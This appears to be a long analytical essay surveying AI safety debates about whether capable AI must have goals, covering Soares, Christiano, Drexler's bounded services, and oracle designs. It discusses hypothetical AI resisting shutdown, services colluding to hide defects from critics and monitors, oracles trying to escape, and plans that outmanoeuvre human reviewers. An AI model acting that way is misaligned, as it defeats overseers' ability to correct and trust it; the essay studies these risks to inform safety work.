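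Their sharpest disagreement was about alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that if people could safely get an AI to do it, they would do better to use a less dangerous AI for some other pivotal act. Ngo said this was a crux for him, but never specified what the research would involve. If it were mostly proving theorems about learning algorithms, Yudkowsky's earlier concession would cover it, but if it required predicting how a superhuman mind might deceive its overseers, it would involve the modelling of minds that worries him. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that AI within some range of ability may be capable of superhuman alignment research but not of a direct pivotal act, and added that AI might pass through this range very quickly.

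### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

By 2023, language models could answer difficult questions, but they did badly at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. Some people asked those who had predicted agents when they would admit their mistake. Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models' weakness at long projects and their apparent lack of wants are "more-or-less the same fact". His examples of tasks that AI could not yet do well were novel large-scale engineering and writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing.

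Soares uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, they might reasonably describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

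His argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifted to a new target at each obstacle would not reliably reach the original one.
3. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore return to the same target after each obstacle.
4. Returning to the same target despite obstacles is wanting in the behaviourist sense.

A system can do well on short tasks with a weak tendency to return to its target after obstacles, but it needs a very strong one for long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 50 obstacles and that failing to return to the target after any one of them ruins it. A system that returns 90% of the time would finish about 0.5% of such projects. At 99% it would finish about 61%, and at 99.9% about 95%.

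Soares also claims, with what he says is "even less argument", that an AI may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on or asked for, just as humans did not end up wanting to maximize their number of descendants. In his view, such an AI would treat people trying to shut it down as one more obstacle.

The four steps are close to true by definition, as Soares says. However, they apply to whatever completes the task, which might be a company or a team that uses an AI. The conclusion about shutdown also requires that the AI itself wants something, and that what it wants differs from the goal people gave it.

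### Replies to Soares

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, made this objection in the comments. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" Christiano would test whether it wants X by asking the same question about another quantity, Y. If its answer serves Y just as well, the system is applying its knowledge of cause and effect to whatever question it receives, but if the answer still promotes X, the system has a preference of its own.

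Christiano accused Soares of using "wanting" in two senses. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asked them to achieve X. If that counts as wanting, the user can change what the model wants by changing the prompt. He argued that the case for AI risk depends on wants that people can't control or test, and called it "a sleight of hand" to infer those wants from a definition that covers any system that helps complete a long task.

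He did expect powerful AIs to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different contexts is likely to want the reward itself, or something that consistently accompanied it in training. He thought this tendency would grow as models became more competent, but denied that it had much to do with long tasks in particular. His argument therefore supports premise 4, about outcome-based training. He also thought people who had expected agents should already have been revising their views somewhat, because AI systems were managing longer and longer tasks.

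Another commenter defended Soares by quoting one of his earlier comments on why a planning AI can't write the whole plan in advance. A plan for 20 biology experiments with three possible results each would need about 3.5 billion branches to cover every sequence of results, and someone would have to work out what each surprising result meant before anyone had seen it. Soares compared this to an oracle that tells a chess player all of their moves before the game starts. He thought an oracle asked for such a plan could only fail, recommend running some other reasoner in real time, or ask for each new observation and return one action at a time. In the last case, the actions might be inscrutable, and people would have to make the oracle itself safe.

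Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, saw no problem with asking for one action at a time. His example was an AI that works towards a six-month objective while a human reviews each hour of its work and rates how promising it looks. Training would reward actions that seem good to the reviewer. The AI might come to want approval, but would be much less likely to want the six-month outcome. Greenblatt accepted that this might make the AI less effective, and compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps track of the long-term plan. A commenter objected that companies work only because employees want to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt agreed that some kind of wanting was involved, but doubted that it had to be about the long run. He thought this difference mattered a lot for how dangerous an AI would be.

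He and Soares are talking about different parts of the arrangement. Soares is right that asking an AI repeated questions doesn't remove the need to steer. But it lets a person keep the goal in mind, so the AI doesn't have to retain it from one question to the next. Whether the person controls the result depends on how well they understand the answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought Christiano and Greenblatt were criticising a claim that Soares had not made. He argued that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. He thought people should first accept that AIs that can do long tasks also have wants, and then ask whether those wants will be visible and easy to control. Greenblatt's example assumed that humans had engineered the goal-seeking and could read the model's written reasoning.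 He conceded that both protections would fail if most of an AI's power came from reinforcement learning. On this account, the danger again depends more on training methods than on the length of the task.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, reviewed the post in December 2024. He thought its main insight was that people worried about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals by themselves, while investors who want an AI that can found and run companies see this as a problem to solve. If the investors solve it, the worried people will no longer have that reason for relief. Byrnes considered this important but not new. He voted strongly against including the post in a collection of the year's best work because he thought it did not address the real counterarguments.

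Byrnes described three ways in which disaster might be avoidable even if Soares is right:

- An AI could want to achieve a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity, and the second desire could win when they conflict.
- Its developers could build the want in such a way that turning against them never looks attractive to it.
- People could decline to build AIs that pursue long-term goals by themselves, and keep humans in the loop.

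Only the last is agency restriction. Byrnes considers it possible in principle but sees economic and other pressures as the obstacle. That obstacle is premise 7 of the critics' case, so on his reading premise 2 adds little to the case.

### A rocket, a space programme and a company

How far the three claims hold depends on the task, and large projects contain several kinds.

Designing a rocket requires comparing many shapes, materials and engines by how each would perform, so somebody has to search over outcomes. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI might produce the design in a single pass, the way a language model often answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, notice what they had left out of the specification, and ask again. They might miss the flaws in some designs, but nothing in the process would be searching for designs with flaws they would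 miss.

The same commenter understood Yudkowsky to think that superhuman engineering requires trying ideas, seeing them fail and trying others, which is a way of working around obstacles. Yudkowsky may be right, but those failures can happen inside a simulation, and the target can be a design that meets the specification. The AI would then search for a design without caring whether anyone built it. Another commenter worried that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant would have to anticipate obstacles as well as an agent does. This is a good reason to treat the oracle's abilities as dangerous, but it doesn't show that the oracle would use them for anything other than answering the question.

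Running the programme that builds the rocket is different because nobody could plan in advance for every combination of problems, such as a supplier going bankrupt, a test engine exploding or a regulator delaying the launch licence. Soares's argument therefore applies, and something must keep returning to the goal of a launch. That could be a human director who describes each new problem to the AI and chooses among its suggestions. The AI would have to compare options by their outcomes, at least when people could not find good options themselves, but it would not need a preference for the launch that lasted from one question to the next.

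The director could run Christiano's test by asking the AI how to wind the programme down. Equally good advice would be evidence that the AI has no attachment to the launch, although an AI that recognized the test might pass it anyway. The arrangement is also slow. If the programme requires 2,000 decisions that the AI could make in minutes, and the director needs half a day to understand each one, the reviews alone take 1,000 working days, or about four years. Several directors could share the work, but they would then have to coordinate. And if they approve suggestions they don't understand, the AI is effectively running the programme.

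Founding a company has an even less fixed target. The founder may change the product and the customers several times, rivals respond to every move, and the work doesn't end with a launch. Ngo thought that being a chief executive requires coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), whereas mathematics relies much more on recognizing patterns. A human founder could still supply the motivation and ask an AI for advice. However, a rival who let an AI act without waiting for approval might react first to every change in the market. The argument that the AI must pursue the goal by itself is strongest here, but it depends on competition.

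A pivotal act could combine these kinds of work. To melt the world's GPUs, someone would have to design the nanosystems, and a planner whose only goal was to meet a specification might do that. The machines would then have to operate in the open world, where, as Yudkowsky notes, there are "lots of complicated details". Billions of machines can't ask a human about each detail, so the designers would have to build in the responses or put a fast system in charge. An act that people could carry out slowly would not require this, so Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on his short deadline, which rules out slower methods that rely more on people.

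### What rewarding results adds to a predictor

Christiano expects that training a model with rewards will make it want things. If he is right, a predictor that needs outcome-based training to become useful will also come to want things. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, so researchers can compare a model before and after this training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted how many problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning a model solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

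1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and that it left them unable to find some others.

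Making many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can recognize the right one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that avoids this requirement. It repeatedly rewrites parts of a base model's answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. This favours answers to which the model assigns a high overall probability. For instance, if the model gave two complete answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling them would make them about 84% and 16%. The method needs no further training, reward or answer key, but it uses more computing power for each answer.

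The method raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on 500 competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the same model's score to 78.5%. On a programming test that this training had not covered, the model scored 32.9% with ordinary sampling, 57.3% with the new method, and 53.7% after reinforcement learning. So on these problems, the method gave a model with no outcome-based training most of the benefit of that training.

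Other researchers dispute the general conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, point out that a base model given many attempts can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage over the base models. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and report that it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The original model had already learned from the outputs of a larger model trained by reinforcement learning, so it was not a pure predictor of human text.

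These experiments support Ngo's view that much reasoning ability can come from prediction. But they used short problems with answers that a computer can check, and Yudkowsky had already accepted that an AI might become superhuman at such problems without agency. A model can attempt a mathematics problem 1,000 times and keep the best result, which is impossible with a project like a space programme. The experiments therefore cannot show how much outcome-based training adds on long tasks, where an early mistake affects the steps that follow. They also measure only whether the models succeed, so they leave open whether the training gave the models goals that the base models lack.

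Selecting the best of many attempts is also a search, even though the model does not run it. When a test program picks the one working solution out of 128, the model and program together have compared candidates by their results. This is evidence that the search and the knowledge can be in different parts of a system, but it does not show that useful work can be done without the search.

### Trained habits and reasoning from outcomes

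The dispute resumed in 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei argued that people who predict inevitable disaster mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. One of their hidden assumptions, he wrote, is that AI models pursue a single narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner", whereas Anthropic's researchers had found the models far more psychologically complex.

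A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that power-seeking is a general feature of competition, seen in markets, biology and games. The critic argued that if it didn't emerge in some form, the AI would not be powerful enough for what its developers wanted. A commenter who defended Amodei contrasted two programming agents. One searches for the actions that would maximize the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has "shaped cognition", meaning that training has given it habits that produce good code. The second agent might understand the argument for taking over the world and even find it logically sound, but would not act on it, because nothing had shaped the agent to maximize that probability.

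The defender argued that people use both kinds of thinking. They could not reach the Moon without reasoning from consequences, but research on expertise suggests that in most established fields such reasoning is a mark of novices, while experts see the right move and make it. The critic thought people were the wrong evidence to use, since human failures have many causes. He would look instead at fiercely competitive situations with few limits on time or resources, where outstanding success is possible.

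Habits can be very useful in an established field with many past cases, such as most programming and perhaps much of rocket design. They help less when a problem is new and experience is scarce, which is how Yudkowsky describes a pivotal act. But even the Moon landing relied on thousands of specialists who mostly used trained skills, while managers compared plans and kept the programme on course. The defender did not claim that these arguments were strong enough to justify the risk of building AGI.

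The critic also said that his position would survive even if developers built a useful AI without these tendencies, because someone else could then build a strictly more powerful system that had them, probably with less effort. He was no longer defending premise 2, since he had allowed that the first AI could do the job. He was instead objecting that other people would choose to build the second one.

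## Whether bounded AI services can replace agents

Even if a project requires searching over outcomes, people could split the search among many systems that each finish a small job and stop. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In his account, general intelligence can belong to a growing collection of services rather than to a single machine. One service translates, another designs aircraft, and others develop new services whenever people ask for something the collection can't yet do.

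Drexler's proposal allows AI services to plan, and he expects them to become far better at their tasks than any human. The proposal is therefore less restrictive than LawZero's Predictor and harder to dismiss as useless. Critics have to argue instead that the services would turn into an agent, or that an agent would outperform them.

### Research without a self-improving machine

Drexler was responding to a scenario in which an AI rewrites itself, gets better at rewriting itself, and ends up as a superintelligent agent. He starts from how AI research already works, as a set of separate tasks in which people devise training methods, search for better network designs, build benchmarks and test products. He argues that if AI gradually automates human tasks in general, it will automate these too. He points to work from 2017 in which programs discovered new network designs and training algorithms,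 although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

As this automation spreads, AI speeds up the development of AI, but no particular system has to improve itself. Drexler calls agents "useful products, not necessary components". He also argues that a machine would have to be very good at building AI before it could turn itself into a superintelligent agent. Its developers would have access to that ability before the machine could plan a takeover, and they could use it to automate ordinary research instead.

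Drexler concludes that there is no compelling reason to build a self-modifying, general-purpose agent, because the collection of services could do anything such an agent could do. This conclusion is less secure than his point about research because it assumes that people can divide the work and recombine the results without losing much.

His favourite example of a service is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, history and human motives, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. This knowledge would improve the translation without giving the system a reason to change the world.

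### Optimization inside a bounded task

Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could justify converting all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. But a service that must return the best move it can find in ten seconds on one computer gains nothing from owning more computers next year.

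He also argues that stronger optimization can make a bounded service safer. Engineers who optimize a car for racing make it unable to carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalize a service for the computing power it uses, training should remove any planning that doesn't help with the task.

Whether bounded AI services can replace agents depends on how developers score the services. Suppose they score a vaccine-design service on the quality of its designs minus the computing it uses. One version earns 90 for quality and uses 10 units of computing, so it scores 80. Another uses 5 more units to model the regulator's staff. If this doesn't improve the designs, the second version scores 75 and is discarded. But if the developers measure quality by whether the regulator approves the design, modelling the staff might raise the quality score to 98. The second version would then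 score 83, and the developers would keep it. A time limit on each task would not prevent this, because training would still reward the service for influencing people.

Drexler's position allows predictors to search internally. A service could contain an inner optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and still be acceptable to him if the optimizer's search served the task and ended when the task did. He could even grant that prediction alone produces planners, but he denies that planning within many separate tasks must combine into one system with a lasting goal. A service with a standing preference would be a problem for him, but he expects other services to expose it.

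### A vaccine split among services

An early draft of a paper by Soares imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer, an instruction that doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to hand over biomedical research as a single task. It consists of many different jobs, and law and institutional rules already require people to oversee the dangerous ones.

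Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine against a new respiratory virus. Drexler doesn't work through this case, but his accounts of biomedical research and engineering design suggest the following division of labour.

| Stage | Outcomes compared | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Protection, price, ease of storage | Officials and doctors, helped by a service that turns their wishes into a specification |
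| Proposing vaccines | Predicted immune responses to thousands of candidates | Several competing design services |
| Criticizing them | Predicted side effects and manufacturing faults | Separate services that developers score on finding real flaws |
| Choosing what to test | Benefits, costs and risks of the best candidates | Scientists and officials |
| Testing | Results in cells, animals and volunteers | Laboratory and statistical services, then an ethics committee and the regulator |
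| Planning production | Cost and speed of different factories and suppliers | Planning services, then officials |

The design services generate candidate molecules, simulate them and score the results. This is consequentialist cognition, because each service selects molecules by their predicted effects in a human body. The critics also predict outcomes, but they look for bad ones.

The services don't have to put a monetary value on a life. Suppose vaccine A prevents 92% of severe cases at $20 a dose, B prevents 85% at $4, and C prevents 84% at $6, and all three have the same side effects. B is more effective and cheaper than C, so a service can drop C whatever the ministry's priorities are. Officials then choose between A and B based on those priorities. Drexler recommends this method, known as Pareto comparison, because people's preferences often don't reduce to a single score.

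He also wants developers to score advice by how well it would work if people followed it, as with the planning oracle. The design services then have no incentive to talk officials into choosing A.

If the regulator rejects A, no service automatically looks for a way around the decision, because the design services have finished their work and the planning services have no instruction to obtain approval. Officials can ask for a safer version, switch to B or give up. Somebody still has to keep the whole project directed at getting a vaccine, as Soares's argument about long tasks implies, but in this arrangement the ministry does this.

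### Whether the services would add up to an agent

The ministry could also write a program that passes each result to the next service. If the regulator refused approval, the program would ask a planning service how to get it, carry out the best plan and try again. Every service would still perform a bounded task, but the whole network would reliably steer towards approval, and so would want it in the behaviourist sense. Carlsmith's automated chief executive works in the same way.

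Drexler accepts that people could combine services into anything up to a fully unified agent, and he says there is no "bright line" between agents and non-agents. He denies only that services naturally merge into a unified agent. An individual service may count as a rational agent in the technical sense that its choices maximize some utility function, but this condition is so weak that even a system that acts only once meets it. A group of such services doesn't automatically count as a rational agent, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and some may have opposing tasks. A user can consult a design service and then ask one of its critics for a second opinion, which is impossible if there is only one agent to ask.

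The case is harder if the services secretly cooperate. Several of them might have acquired similar hidden preferences, for example, and the critics might approve a design that they know to be harmful. Drexler thinks such collusion is easy to prevent. It is most likely when there are only a few systems with similar histories and aims, when they can observe one another's actions repeatedly, and when the scheme can succeed even if one of them defects. Developers can use many different systems, give each only the information it needs, and run fresh copies that remember nothing of earlier tasks, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception.

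Suppose five critics each have a 70% chance of reporting a hidden defect. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance could be as high as 30%. If only one critic reports a defect, people must also be able to tell whether it is right. An animal experiment may settle a dispute about a drug's side effects, but there may be no such test for a dispute about a plan's effects on international politics.

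Drexler also considers whether superintelligent services would infer that others like them exist and coordinate with them without communicating. He replies that services this capable would also infer that developers had set up different systems to catch them, and would see that deception was too risky. This reply depends on developers having actually built different systems. Whether they do depends partly on cost, since running five copies of one model is cheaper than developing five models.

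Competition could also produce agent-like behaviour without any secret agreement. If customers keep using the services that serve them best, the surviving services will be ones that secure more customers and computing power. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", by analogy with a plant that bends towards the light, and compares them to the growth of an economy. He is right that such growth needs no central planner, but the process selects services for their effects on people, which consequence invariance forbids. If a service became manipulative in this way, the manipulation would not have emerged spontaneously, because the market would have rewarded it. Drexler warns that competition may favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them, and he calls for further study of how agent-like behaviour might arise among connected services.

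### Whether one general system would do better

In *Book Review* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander found much of Drexler's case sensible but raised several doubts, including that some tasks have too few past examples to train a specialist. His example is planning a defence against a nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Alexander reports that Drexler agrees such work may need a system with a broad model of the world that can learn as it goes, but would still call it a service. Drexler's reply is fair as far as goals are concerned, because a strategist with broad knowledge can answer one question and stop. But such a system lacks some of the safety of specialists, since one that can plan a nuclear defence probably knows enough to plan many other things.

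Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train. Developers could put an AI in a simulated world and let it learn by competing, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Human intelligence developed in a somewhat similar way, along with human drives. Drexler answers that developers can train a system on broad experience and then give it bounded tasks, just as people can learn a skill in an open-ended environment and then use it for a limited job. He concedes that systems trained this way carry special risks, because they learn to act flexibly among people. Neither had evidence about what such training would do to an AI's goals. That question belongs to premise 4, since the AI would learn from success in its world.

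Alexander's remaining doubt resembled Arbital's point that an AI that can't plan its own thinking may fall behind one that can. Drexler's services can plan their own thinking as long as the planning serves the current task, so this objection is stronger against a pure predictor than against CAIS.

Dividing the work also has drawbacks. When the vaccine's design service passes a molecule to the factory planner, it may leave out information the planner needs. A single system that handled both jobs could change the molecule as soon as it detected a production problem. Ngo's view that a chief executive needs long-term memory and coherence suggests that these drawbacks would be greatest in management, where the parts of the job affect one another most. In engineering, a precise specification can carry most of the necessary information from one service to the next.

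In 2019 Drexler doubted that training a single system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage, because researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. But a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakens the case for building services as separate, narrow programs, though it doesn't show that a system with many abilities needs a lasting goal to use them.

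### How much control the human choice provides

People who choose among options may be too slow, or may approve whatever the machine recommends. Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as steering missiles and trading shares within fractions of a second. For strategic decisions, he argues that an AI good enough to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead. People can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as in American nuclear planning.

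As the services in the vaccine project get faster, human decisions take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose there are eight decisions that take a week each, and laboratory work and trials take forty weeks. The decisions then account for one-sixth of the total. If better simulations let the services finish the technical work in two weeks, the same decisions would account for 80%, and during an epidemic the ministry would be under great pressure to skip them.

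Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could quickly scan a menu of options and choose by gut feeling. This would leave the leader with little control, because whoever wrote the menu would already have made most of the decision, especially if all the proposals came from versions of the same model. He also proposes services that predict which consequences people would object to, so that officials can concentrate on those. Good predictions would help, but officials would then depend on an AI to identify what deserved their attention.

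He expects senior leaders to keep their authority because they won't want to lose it. That is plausible, but leaders can keep the formal power to decide long after they stop understanding the decisions. Human choice gives real control only where people can check the options or can reject all of them without serious harm. The ministry can do both when it compares two tested vaccines, but a general under attack may not be able to do either.

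### Drexler's revisions after language models

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report in light of language models such as GPT-4. He thought its general picture still fit, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single model could now provide many services, adapted to each by further training or a prompt. He concluded that a general system can fill a narrow role.

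Language models also supported Drexler's distinction between learning and acting. They had acquired broad knowledge from text, with little or no trial and error in the world, so developers had less need for the open-ended training that Alexander worried about. Drexler thought the models had no goals of their own but could play the part of someone who did.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that advanced services would make general-purpose agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. In 2023 he wrote that even his service-based model anticipates a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. Language models added to his concern, because a model that can portray many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. General agents also seemed more directly within reach than he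 had thought, and he still expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable. He accepted that language models weakened his argument that a unified agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services, though he didn't think they refuted it.

A model that plays such a part gets an imitated goal from the prompt, so this danger doesn't require a predictor to develop a preference by itself. The goal becomes dangerous when the surrounding software lets the model act on it.

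Drexler's later work emphasizes how people arrange AI systems more than how narrow each system is. According to the subtitle of *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, people don't have to trust entities smarter than they are. "Orchestrating Intelligence", published in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in June 2025, describes being a generalist as one more specialized role.

He brought these ideas together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of articles. It recommends an "agency architecture", where "agency" means an organization, such as a space agency. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialized systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report what went wrong. He still accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and resist interference,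 but he denies that a highly capable system must have such a goal.

Drexler says that developments since 2023 have confirmed his view, because systems made of several components have become dominant and most "agentic" software organizes work on particular tasks instead of pursuing its own goals. He cites a 2024 observation by Berkeley AI researchers that the best results increasingly come from such compound systems. This supports his claim that people can get powerful results by combining components. It is little evidence about his safety claims, because a compound system can include diverse critics and regular human decisions, or it can be a dozen copies of one model that share messages and run for days without any human decisions. The second arrangement meets several of the conditions he listed in 2019 as favouring collusion. The components are also more general than he first expected,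 so the limits on each one depend heavily on its instructions, its permissions and the software around it.

In the LessWrong discussion *how and why to read drexler on ai*, one reader complained that the retrospective moves too quickly from calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity" to saying that structured workflows make agents unnecessary. The complaint is justified. A workflow can assign a model a bounded task, but it can't guarantee that the model will stay within those bounds, particularly if developers trained it by rewarding results. Drexler's answer is that other components will catch models that exceed their bounds. This works only if those components are different enough from the models to detect the problem and people can still act on the warning.

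## Dangers that need no goal inside the system

The monitors in Drexler's architecture are meant to catch a component that exceeds its task. But a system can stay within its task, have no preference about the world, and still return an answer that leads to disaster. Premise 6 of the critics' case concerns such answers, so it doesn't depend on any predictor developing a goal.

### A script for paperclips

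*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that has better intuition than any human but also has the limits a cautious designer would choose. It has no wants and no memory between calls, each call allows about ten seconds' worth of human thought, and training never rewarded it for gathering resources. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

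The model didn't need a motive to write this. It only had to represent that language models can turn ideas into simple programs, and that the helpful assistant described in its prompt would know that.

The user reads the program and doesn't run it. If the user had run it, it might have crashed, sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders. In the worst version, some of the calls return code that coordinates the other calls, and a self-improving system soon forms around a model that is no smarter than before. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend calling a different model. Even if the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice might be to build self-replicating nanotechnology, which somebody could then use to kill everyone. Veedrac concludes that great skill at general tasks makes dangerous options available, and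 that an agent "merely actualizes this danger".

The last stage of the story is speculation, since nothing in it shows that many ten-second thoughts would add up to a superintelligence. The model is also not a pure predictor, because its developers tuned it to give good answers. A model that only predicted text would return what a typical writer would have put next, probably the online shops. The danger therefore depends on how strongly developers or users select for answers that work. Veedrac also concedes, importantly for agency restriction, that the user can easily leave the program alone, and that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

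### When most of the plans that work are harmful

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth explains why selecting for plans that work might also select for harmful ones. He imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nobody has chosen or carried out any of them. He expects most of the plans near the top to involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any hard task. He also expects most ways of acquiring them to be bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. On this view, the danger comes from searching for plans that work, whether an agent or an oracle does the searching.

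Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidate plans are harmful, and that 1% of harmful plans would succeed but only 0.1% of safe ones would. Out of 100,000 plans, 10,000 are harmful and 100 of those succeed, while 90,000 are safe and 90 of those succeed. Harmful plans therefore make up 100 of the 190 successful plans, or about 53%. Selecting for success by asking for a plan that works raises the chance of a harmful plan from 10% to 53%, although nothing in the system prefers harm.

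The result depends on how much more often harmful plans succeed than safe ones. The harmful share of successful plans would stay at 10% if both kinds succeeded equally often, but would rise to about 92% if harmful plans succeeded a hundred times as often. Wentworth in effect claims that this ratio is large for hard tasks, but nobody has measured it for any task.

The result also depends on what share of the proposed plans are harmful to begin with. Wentworth counts all possible plans, but a system that learned from human writing would mostly propose plans like those people have written, and few of those involve seizing power. If 0.1% of its proposals were harmful, and harmful plans were ten times as likely to succeed as the others, about 1% of the successful plans would be harmful.

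An optimistic researcher might suggest that people read the plans and throw out the harmful ones. The dialogue argues that people may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many before they find a good one. In the example, only one plan in about 1,100 is both safe and successful. But if the system can pick out the plans that work, people need to read only 190, and nearly half of those are safe.

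The danger then depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they catch 90% of the harmful plans and wrongly reject 10% of the safe ones, 10 harmful and 81 safe plans remain, so the share of harmful plans falls to 11%. If they catch 99%, it falls to about 1%. Developers could also train the system to offer only plans that look reasonable, but this would be outcome-based training with the reviewers' approval as the reward, and it might teach the system to produce plans whose harm is harder to see.

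### Whether people could check a plan that matters

Yudkowsky argues that no AI output is both powerful enough for a pivotal act and simple enough for people to check. If people can't perform the act today, a plan for it must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century given the design of an air conditioner, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

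This is a good argument that people could not have thought of the plan themselves, but checking a plan can be much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal proof that mathematicians spent decades looking for. The medieval builders could learn what the air conditioner does by switching it on. Doctors use some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

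Testing works only if people can survive a failure and the harm appears during the test. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible for an act that has to work the first time and everywhere at once, such as releasing self-replicating machines. It is weaker for an act that people can carry out in stages. For example, if the AI produced a new method for aligning AI systems, people could try it on weak systems first, although Yudkowsky doubts that success with weak systems would carry over to powerful ones.

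### Where the difficulty begins

Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by replacing the cancer cure with other tasks. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he listed tasks including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. The argument must therefore start to hold somewhere between those extremes, and he asked why curing cancer falls on the dangerous side.

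One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a company are both hard, but only founding a company is entangled with the world. Ngo replied that this doesn't explain why danger begins at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought that an AI able to outwit competitors in an established industry would be close to realizing that it could outwit people in general. That may be true, but it concerns what the AI could think of, whereas Ngo was asking how agentic the first AI able to do the task would have to be.

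Even a request to win at chess becomes dangerous if it is broad enough. One commenter imagined an oracle that looks for the plan most likely to beat a particular grandmaster. The oracle suggests asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster had an affair there, understands the question as a threat, and loses on purpose. An ordinary chess program would never produce this plan, because its designers let it choose only among legal moves.

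A narrow request can therefore limit the harm even when the system's knowledge is broad. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle that picks its answer from a list people already consider safe. If asked which of 32 compounds to test next, it would return one name, which is five bits of information. They designed it to be safe even if the oracle is a superintelligence trying to escape, so it offers more protection than a system without goals should need.

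However, Armstrong and O'Rourke's list only has to exclude answers that would help the oracle escape. To guard against harmful plans, people would also have to know that every option on the list is safe to carry out. Somebody must write the list first, so the oracle can choose among known compounds but can't invent a new one. Longer answers bring back some of the risk. They warn that if two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer, the halves may be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

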